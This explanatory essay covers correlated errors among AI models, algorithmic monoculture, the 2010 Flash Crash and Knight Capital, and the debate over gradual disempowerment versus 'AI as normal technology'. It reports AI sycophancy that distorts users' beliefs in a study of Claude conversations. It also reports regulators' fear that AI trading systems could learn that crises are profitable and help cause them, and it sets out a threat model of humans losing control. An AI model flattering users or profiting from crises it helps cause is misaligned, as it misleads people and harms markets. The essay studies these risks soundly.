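The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. There are three candidates, two good (worth 1 to a firm) and one bad (worth 0). A firm's own staff put the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm never puts the bad candidate first, but puts them second 56% of the time and last 44%. Neither method favours one good candidate over the other. A firm can then expect:

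| | The other firm uses its own staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses its own staff | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| It uses the algorithm | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get 0.72, when they would have got 0.74 if both had relied on their own staff to rank candidates. The loss falls on whichever firm chooses second. The other firm has already hired the algorithm's first choice, and the algorithm's second choice is good only 44% of the time. A fresh ranking by the second firm's own staff would have found the remaining good candidate 60% of the time. Both firms still choose the algorithm because they pick a method before they know who will choose first, and the algorithm is much better for the first choice.

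Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that produces this trap, provided the rankings meet two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. This makes a fresh opinion worth having.
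- A firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because a worse judge leaves better people behind.

They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The theorem shows that harmful algorithms exist, not that they are common. An algorithm that is accurate enough makes both firms better off, and the loss in the example is under 3%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there, but it doesn't settle the question for other models. Raghavan himself has become less worried, and in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden argue that the usual objections to monoculture fail and that the better ones aren't decisive. In particular, they doubt that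 monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

The 2021 result still matters for how institutions test a system before delegating to it. If only one firm tried the algorithm, it would correctly find that the algorithm did better than its staff. But a test inside one firm can't reveal a loss that appears only when its competitors use the algorithm too.

### Different models, same mistakes

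Buying from different suppliers helps avoid monoculture only to the extent that their models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using two public collections of test results. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

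| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In one study, models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often on them, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Buying a second model from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion.

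Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Good models mostly miss hard questions, which may be hard because they have a tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether agreement is excessive depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one compares. People who sit the same exam also fall for the same tempting answers, so these figures do not show that models are more alike than people. The cause of the agreement matters less to an institution that relies on the answers, because it gets no warning when two systems give the same wrong answer.

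Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 language models and real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% had none. If all the firms used the same model, the same quarter of applicants would get every interview, leaving 75% with none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion is an error.

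The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they preferred if all the firms used the same model, because the favourites received many offers and could choose. Firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest model from each company. The latest models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the overlap.

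*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested whether pooling answers helps by putting legal questions to 15 models. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best before testing them all.

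In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a model traded forecasts with each other. They were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation between the errors of two copies was 0.68, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth:

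N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For ten copies, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A thousand copies would be worth less than 1.5.

Agreement among AI systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. When several chatbots gave much the same tariff formula in 2025, their answers were not independent opinions. Shared errors also affect AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

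### The Flash Crash

Correlated errors are most dangerous when they happen faster than anyone can respond, as Wiener feared. The best-documented examples come from financial markets, and the two best-known involved automated systems without modern AI.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). Investors were already nervous about events in Europe when a large fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to a passage from the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold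 at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

Under that rule, heavy trading counts as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had run short of outside buyers and were passing the same contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200, according to the figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The extra volume allowed the selling program to sell faster. Meanwhile, buy orders fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

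An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The rebound began with this pause, according to SEC and CFTC slides from later that month (2010). The pause gave people and programs time to detect that the price was too low and resume buying.

Individual shares did not recover as smoothly as the futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, but orders went to other exchanges that had not. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture were still falling as the futures rose, and some changed hands for one cent, according to the CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes how many trading firms had also set their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Stopping protected each firm, but when many stopped together, the market lost the buyers it needed.

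The CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on one seller. It said that the fund manager was hedging legitimately, that CME's own markets had functioned properly and that its controls had worked as designed. The exchange had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may well have been right on all three points. The selling program also followed its rule. The failure came from how programs reacted to each other, which makes the Flash Crash a good example of structural risk.

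### Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was much simpler. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update stopped its order system from recognising when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to the SEC's account in CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC found that Knight had traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

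Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order system and identified an error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed those messages as alerts. Once trading began, the staff searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight had a tool that monitored its risk but had not connected it to the order system, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders.

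One firm made this mistake and bore most of the loss. If a dozen firms had installed the same update that morning, they would all have made the same error at once, and the losses might have spread to the firms that traded with them.

### AI in finance: what regulators have seen and what they fear

So far, regulators have reported much less harm from modern AI in finance than these older cases might suggest. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance or trading. One reason was that firms thought such systems were too hard to interpret and predict. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

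These assessments depend on the quality of the information behind them. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, told the G20 governments that authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking the risks, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). Older machine learning is already common. In a 2024 survey cited in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), firms said that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% were fully autonomous. In some of the partly automated uses, people may be delegating decisions by habit, which this kind of survey wouldn't detect.

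The harms regulators fear are still projections. In the same 2025 assessment, the Bank of England said that many lenders could build on the same flawed component, underestimate the same risk and lend too much to the same borrowers. Trading systems might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. They might also learn that crises are profitable and help to cause them. Breeden worries that AI agents will amplify a shock if they all respond to it in the same way.

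The committee expects the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, for a reason similar to the one in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. A firm that deploys trading agents gets the benefit, but the sharper price movements affect the whole market. Each firm may therefore adopt more of this AI than is good for the system, even if it judges its own interests correctly.

Regulators also worry about other AI risks, some of them more urgent than shared decision errors. Breeden said that her most immediate concern was AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 the Bank warned that AI was increasing the risk to British finance. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reported the threats as a possible stock market bubble, cybersecurity and AI companies' debts. A crash in the shares of AI companies would result from investors' decisions about AI, and could happen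 even if no AI system had decided anything.

### People herd too

Staff in real offices are less independent than those in the 1,000-office example. They read the same manuals, attend the same courses and copy each other, so their errors are also correlated. If the manual is wrong 5% of the time, the human offices face the same disaster as the shared system, and they also make their own individual mistakes.

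Finance has many examples. The Bank of England attributes part of the 2008 financial crisis to a collective mispricing of risk. In March 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East, some hedge funds sold positions that many of them held, and hedge funds as a whole cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion. The Bank did not blame AI for either episode.

AI traders might even be steadier than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded in a laboratory market where people tend to create large price bubbles. The models based their trades more on what the asset was worth, and no large bubbles formed. Lee (2026) used AI traders to repeat an earlier human experiment on herding, in which traders can follow either their own information or earlier trades. The AI traders mostly followed their own information, though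 telling them to maximise profit could make them herd.

Both results are encouraging about copying, but they don't remove the danger of correlated errors. Traders who ignore the crowd can still all sell at once if their models misread the news in the same way. Lee's design couldn't detect this because each AI trader's decision was the average response of four models, which smoothed out the differences between them. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements is running with the British and German central banks, may give a better answer. It will put AI portfolio managers into a simulated market, partly to find out what makes their behaviour correlated.

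### What limits the damage

Trading halts have the best evidence behind them. The pause in the futures market worked in 2010 because it covered the whole market for the contract, while the slowdown at a single stock exchange failed because traders could use other exchanges. Breeden said central banks are exploring whether AI trading needs market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. A halt suits trading because most people lose little by waiting a few minutes to buy a share, but it suits a benefits office less well because a claimant may need the money this week.

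A firm's internal limits have to take effect without waiting for a person. Knight Capital's staff had the information, the authority and a strong motive to stop trading, but the firm still lost $460 million while they looked for the cause. A limit connected to the order system would have stopped the orders before staff found the cause.

Spare capacity helps whether people or machines made the error. After a crisis in the British government bond market in autumn 2022, regulators made certain pension investment funds hold larger reserves of cash and easily sold assets. The Bank of England reports that these funds coped well with the turmoil of March 2026 and attributes this partly to the reserves, although the two shocks were not identical. Similarly, an appeals body that could correct 1,000 decisions instead of 200 would help the offices cope with a large number of errors.

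Using different models is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because their errors can overlap. Suppose two systems each err in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second system errs in half of the cases where the first does, both are wrong in 2.5%, ten times as many. An institution adding a second system should therefore measure how far the errors overlap on its own cases. A different method, such as a few fixed rules or a person who has not seen the first answer, may work better.

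It should also treat disagreement among the models as a warning instead of settling it by a vote. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, so sending every disputed question to a lawyer would have caught nearly all of the majority's errors. But the lawyer might have had many questions to answer, and would have needed to know the law better than the models did.

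## Whether growing reliance is itself a safety risk

If a law firm sends its lawyer only the questions on which AI models disagree, she gets less practice every year, and the firm has little reason to train anyone to replace her. The arrangement therefore becomes more dangerous even if the models never get worse. People disagree about whether this danger belongs to AI safety, partly because they define the term differently and partly because they expect different results if a whole society did the same. There is some evidence on what those results would be.

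### What "safety" should cover

On the narrow view, AI safety is about harmful behaviour by the system itself, such as deceiving its users or breaking into a computer. Much of the field works this way in practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that discussion of AI risk has mostly dealt with deliberate misuse and misaligned systems that act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage.

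There is a good practical argument for stopping there. Engineers who train a model can change how it behaves, but they can't give a hospital more nurses or a claimant more time to appeal. If "safety" covers every bad decision people make after consulting a chatbot, it covers much of ordinary management. A company could then claim progress on safety by adding a warning about over-reliance while its models became more deceptive.

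A fault in a system can be hard to separate from the way people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs during training was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on physicians having already identified the condition. The narrow view is right that the model is faulty and the developer should fix it, but it doesn't explain how the fault got through testing, or what a physician who has seen 20 false alerts should do about the next one.

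Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked those questions about accidents for decades. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the operators, their training, their managers and the regulators as well as the machine. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified, because the parts together fail to keep the process within safe limits. Drawing on control theory, she argues that anyone controlling a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a good enough model of how it behaves.

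The loan officer who signs every recommendation has a way to act, since she can refuse to sign. But nobody has told her to look for wrongly rejected applications, she never learns what happened to the people the bank turned away, and she doesn't know which applicants the software tends to misjudge. On Leveson's view, the bank already has a safety problem, though on the narrow view it wouldn't have one until the software made a mistake.

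Leveson's approach has its own drawbacks. Because it treats regulators and managers as part of the system, an investigator can nearly always find something wrong with them, and it becomes harder to say where the system ends. It also works best when somebody is in charge of the whole system. The owner of an airline or a chemical plant can change its procedures, but nobody has that control over an economy.

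The structural view extends the idea of structural risk, meaning harm from incentives and institutions, to society as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Even if every bank, hospital and ministry delegated sensibly and supervised its systems well, people might still end up with less control over their society than any of them intended.

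### From competition to lost control

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument, and they start by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a larger reason is that institutions need people, and that this need has been so constant that it is easy to overlook. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers, so even a selfish ruler or a greedy firm has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

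Competition starts to remove people from decisions. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it all night and update it in a day, while a new employee takes years to train. Minimum wages, payroll taxes and workplace safety rules also apply to the employee but mostly not to the software. A firm that insists on checking every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from other states. This step in the argument has the most evidence behind it. The wish to save on staff drove Robodebt, and the Bank of England expects trading firms to adopt more autonomous AI than is good for the market. It remains uncertain how strong the pressure is when mistakes are expensive, since a firm then loses money by not checking.

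Institutions then need people less. The evidence for this step is an analogy with states funded by oil. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception. It stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions, so the strength of a country's institutions when its government stops depending on citizens may matter a great deal. Nobody has yet observed AI having this effect. According to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people other work to move to, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. The rest of the argument depends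 on that forecast.

Next, people lose the ability to correct course, which takes both skill and leverage. Skills can decline before a machine is good at the task. Medical students who expect AI to read scans may choose other specialties, and the resulting shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a reason to buy the AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Bainbridge's account of automated plants makes the loss of skill plausible, but there is little direct evidence about current AI. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post about a small survey, reports signs of dependence in how people described their own thinking, but notes that the survey doesn't prove AI caused them.

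Losing a skill is also often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. When a person delegates a decision, the skill that matters is the ability to recognise a wrong answer. A physician can safely forget how to calculate a dose by hand if she would still notice that the dose on the screen was ten times too high.

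Growing reliance on AI could also reduce people's leverage over their government. Workers can strike, officials can refuse to carry out an order, and soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd. A government that has replaced these people with AI doesn't have to persuade them. Such refusals have mattered many times in history, but the claim that AI will make them irrelevant is conjecture.

Finally, reversal becomes harder. Anyone who wants to bring people back has to hire and train them while competitors carry on with AI, and over the objections of companies that now have the money to lobby. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people stay fed, but they now depend on the government for that income, and the government no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because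 the more a limit costs firms and countries, the more they gain by evading it. The difficulty of reversal is the least tested step in the argument, and it is the step that turns an ordinary social problem into an existential one.

### How sensible choices add up

An example with invented numbers shows how careful decisions can produce a result that nobody wants. Ten hospitals in a region use the same diagnostic system. Each can also keep a team that can work without it, at a cost of 3 a year. Every year there is a 5% chance that the system fails everywhere for a long time. Such a failure would cost a hospital nothing if it has its own team, 5 if it can borrow one from another hospital, and 40 if no hospital in the region has a team.

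| Hospitals that keep a team | Yearly cost to each that does | Expected yearly cost to each that doesn't | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| One | 3.00 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| All | 3.00 | – | 30.00 |

A hospital that keeps a team pays 3 to avoid an expected loss of at most 2, so every hospital sensibly closes its team, and an auditor looking at any one hospital would find nothing wrong. Together, the hospitals lose an average of 20 a year, when keeping a single team would have cut the total to 5.25.

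The hospitals in the example could solve the problem by splitting the cost of one team, at 0.3 each, and it would be in their interest to do so. Kulveit and colleagues would say that this works only while someone can still train the team, and only if the hospitals can agree. Those conditions are serious, but institutions meet them fairly often, as when cities share a fire brigade.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for a society. In the milder one, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy, the culture or the state. In the other, they can't compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy, and eventually can't afford to live. Neither outcome requires a power-seeking AI, and each system could be following its instructions throughout. Nobody ever decides to delegate everything, so society gets little protection from the theorem that delegating every decision is rational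 only with an almost perfectly aligned agent.

### Objections to the argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because the usual correctives would be weakening at the same time. Voters might want the state to protect jobs, for example, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence both the state and the voters. This is possible, and the tobacco industry did something similar for decades. But most rich countries eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's opposition, so correction can come late and still work. For gradual disempowerment to be permanent, AI would have to remove the means of correction, not just delay their use.

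Another objection is that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, points out. If AI becomes excellent at some tasks and stays poor at others, institutions will still need people for the others, and the argument fails at its second step. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become better than people at almost everything, though this need not happen suddenly.

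That makes the argument hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI is taking over tasks and collapse shortly before it has taken over all of them. If the model is right, rising wages would not be reassuring, and their collapse would give people very little warning.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the framework's assumption that institutions serve people well enough today for feedback to correct them. Robodebt supports this doubt, because the department ignored its own lawyers for years even though it depended on human staff and voters. This may mean that people have less control to lose than the framework assumes, or that institutions that already correct themselves badly will cope even worse with AI. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions are aligned with people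 to some degree, so the objection weakens their starting assumption but doesn't refute their argument.

### AI as normal technology

In the best-known alternative view, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as electricity and to spread about as slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay between a new AI method and its effects, because somebody has to turn the method into a product, organisations have to adopt it, and laws and habits have to change.

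They think the delay is longest where the stakes are high. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is now two years old, and the field changes quickly. Hours of use are also a poor measure of delegation, because an official can delegate a decision by accepting a recommendation in ten seconds.

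Slow adoption is a strong reply to predictions of a sudden AI takeover, but a much weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario of gradual disempowerment is already slow. It gives people more time to correct course, which helps only if they use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Only the safety argument, that people can keep control of AI without aligning it perfectly, conflicts with gradual disempowerment.

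They rest that argument on audits, monitoring, automatic stops, reversible actions and giving each system access only to what it needs, rather than on a person who approves every decision. They expect that such a person would start approving decisions without checking them, or that a less careful competitor would win. The automatic stops come from system safety, Leveson's branch of engineering. They also predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers came to run machines instead of lifting by hand.

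Both sides think competition will shape the outcome, but Kulveit and colleagues expect careful firms to lose, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless firms to lose because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber, whose fatal crash in 2018 also illustrated structural risk, had to sell its self-driving unit.

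But Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a case with the opposite outcome. Social media companies arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what people see, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on such algorithms more. They explain the difference by how easily harm can be attributed to a product, since a car crash is obvious but researchers still dispute what harm news feeds have done.

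Many delegated decisions are more like the news feed. A bank doesn't lose customers over good applicants it wrongly refused, because neither the bank nor the applicants can prove the mistake. Competition is therefore likely to keep AI under control only where errors are visible and hurt whoever made them. Governments can correct some of this, as they did with dangerous mines and meatpacking plants. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, though the pressure to delegate before a rival does may be greatest there.

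Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". When an interviewer for Persuasion (2026) told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt pretty abnormal, he answered that people should take AI seriously. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

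*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, another forum post, raises a more substantial worry. It interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Tim Cook makes now, and asks what human brains will do once machines have replaced them as engines replaced muscles. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people will specify what AI should do and oversee it. That is a good answer if the executive can still tell a bad decision from a good one. If she can't, she is in the same position as the loan officer.

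Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that reliance is harmless. They list growing inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust among the risks of normal AI, and consider these more important than catastrophic risks. They think these risks are extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues on how far the process would go and whether people could reverse it.

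### What people hand over to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on what people delegate to AI. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic led the study, and two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. One model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three ways a conversation could leave someone believing, judging or doing something they would not endorse. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who returned to say they regretted sending a message.

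| What could go wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| The user lets the chatbot judge right and wrong | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| The user hands over a personal decision or action | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.018% is about 270. In some of these, people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

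Rates varied widely by topic, and people were most likely to hand over their judgement on questions where their own values mattered most. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, as did roughly 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

The researchers think the last column is probably too low, because someone who regrets a decision may never go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings could also be too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but a rating one level too high counts a moderate case as severe, and severe cases are so rare that a few such mistakes can noticeably inflate their number. The model also flagged some conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master", which is the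 reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

Two other results suggest the problem may not correct itself. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the rise may only reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot to earn approval could make people more dependent without intending to.

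In this study, Claude most often distorted people's beliefs by agreeing with them too enthusiastically. This is sycophancy, a fault in the model that its developers can work on. Much of the harm in the study would therefore count as a safety problem under any of the three definitions, which makes the narrow view look better than one might expect.

The study is much weaker evidence about society as a whole. It covers one company's consumer product for a week, and it doesn't show what banks, ministries or hospitals delegate. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to society, that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone even if the work they produce no longer reflects their own values, but nothing in the conversations tests this. The researchers also accept that asking for advice isn't in itself a loss of control. A patient who follows a good doctor's orders, for example, defers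 to someone else while still doing what she wants.

### How experts rank over-reliance

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. In late 2025 they ran a three-round Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

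"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth when the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th when they rated severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the whole list, so some may have picked risks that were merely prominent. Alternatively, they may have worried about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture.

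The scale seems badly suited to measuring harm from reliance. Its highest level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, losses of over US$100 billion, or less measurable damage to civilisation. Harm from over-reliance tends to come in many small pieces that nobody adds up, though the total can be large. The sum that Robodebt unlawfully claimed would count as "severe" financial loss, one level below catastrophic.

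The low ranking is also weak evidence for or against the structural view, because the survey split the subject of that view across several categories. Competition between developers ranked second for severity and concentration of power fourth. These are the forces Kulveit and colleagues describe, and an expert who shared their fears could reasonably have rated both very severe and over-reliance fairly mild. The ranking is better evidence that experts don't expect misplaced trust by individuals to do the most damage before 2030.

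The probabilities deserve more caution than the ranking. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including over-reliance, more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took reasonable precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period, although they defined catastrophe far more strictly.

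### What would tell the positions apart

Observations can show which definition helps people prevent harm, although they can't prove a definition wrong. A developer could test the narrow view by giving a randomly chosen half of its users a version of its chatbot that flatters them less. If those users delegated as many decisions as the others but regretted far fewer of them, better models would be most of the remedy. If the regrets continued, the remedy would have to involve something besides the model.

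By contrast, if Leveson is right, the number of harmed patients should depend more on a hospital's procedures than on which version of a diagnostic tool it has. Hospitals could test this by using one tool under several sets of procedures. If the prediction held, it would be a mistake to leave procedures out of what counts as safety. The results so far tend to support the prediction. Compulsory checks helped Anthropic's shop, and one rule about pausing trade stopped the fall in the futures market without anyone changing the trading programs.

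Testing the structural view requires evidence collected over time. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These would show how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A hospital or benefits office could find that out by switching its system off for a day every few months and measuring how well the staff manage. If they did worse each year while the system's everyday results improved, that would show they were losing skill. If managers cancelled the exercise because competitors didn't run one, that would be evidence of pressure to delegate.

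Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if staff kept passing such tests of skill, if firms that audit their AI took business from firms that don't, and if organisations were slow to hand over serious decisions even to systems that could make them well. This evidence would not show what happens to a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes, because those effects might take decades to become visible. The tests could start now, and each organisation should hold its first one before it dismisses the people who remember how to do the work, because it needs a baseline to measure any decline.

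## Telling an AI failure from a human error

After a harmful decision, an investigator has to work out, often from incomplete records, whether the organisation should repair its AI system, change how people use it, or replace whoever is in charge. No standard test exists for this. The four questions below are a working method that combines ideas from accident investigation and law. Nobody has checked whether two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion.

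1. Would a competent person with the same brief and the same information have made the same mistake?
2. Would written rules, or a pencil, have produced the same result?
3. Did the system warn its users, and did they ignore the warning?
4. Would changing the system prevent a repeat, or would changing the procedure?

### Where the questions come from

Accident investigators use the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s, to decide whether to blame someone for an accident. They imagine an equally qualified person in the same situation. If that person would probably have made the same mistake, the cause lies mostly in the situation, and punishing the individual will achieve little. Courts do something similar when they compare a defendant with a reasonable person. Investigators can apply the test to an AI system by imagining a competent person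 in its place. If that person would have given the same bad answer, the fault is probably in what people asked for or in the information they supplied.

The question about rules and pencils adapts the law's "but for" test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. In an English case from 1968, a hospital doctor negligently sent away a man who had drunk poisoned tea, and the man died. The hospital was not liable, because treatment would probably have come too late to save him. If a program of written rules would have given the same result as an AI system, nothing the system learned caused the harm. If a clerk with a pencil would also have given that result, automation added at most speed and scale, though these can account for most of the harm, as they did in Robodebt.

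The question about warnings comes from product liability. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it should have known about, and a user who ignores a clear warning may have to bear some of the loss. But under American law, a manufacturer is generally expected to remove a danger from the design if it reasonably can, not just warn about it. A chatbot that attaches the same caution to every answer also gives users no reason to distrust any particular one.

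The question about repeats comes from aviation. The international rules on investigating air accidents make prevention the only objective and leave blame to others. An investigator can therefore recommend whatever would best prevent another accident, even if the people who have to make the change did nothing wrong.

### The tariff formula

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. He described them as half of what each country charged the United States through tariffs and other trade barriers. Two days later the main American share index, the S&P 500, had lost 9% of its value, according to *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. On 9 April Trump suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days.

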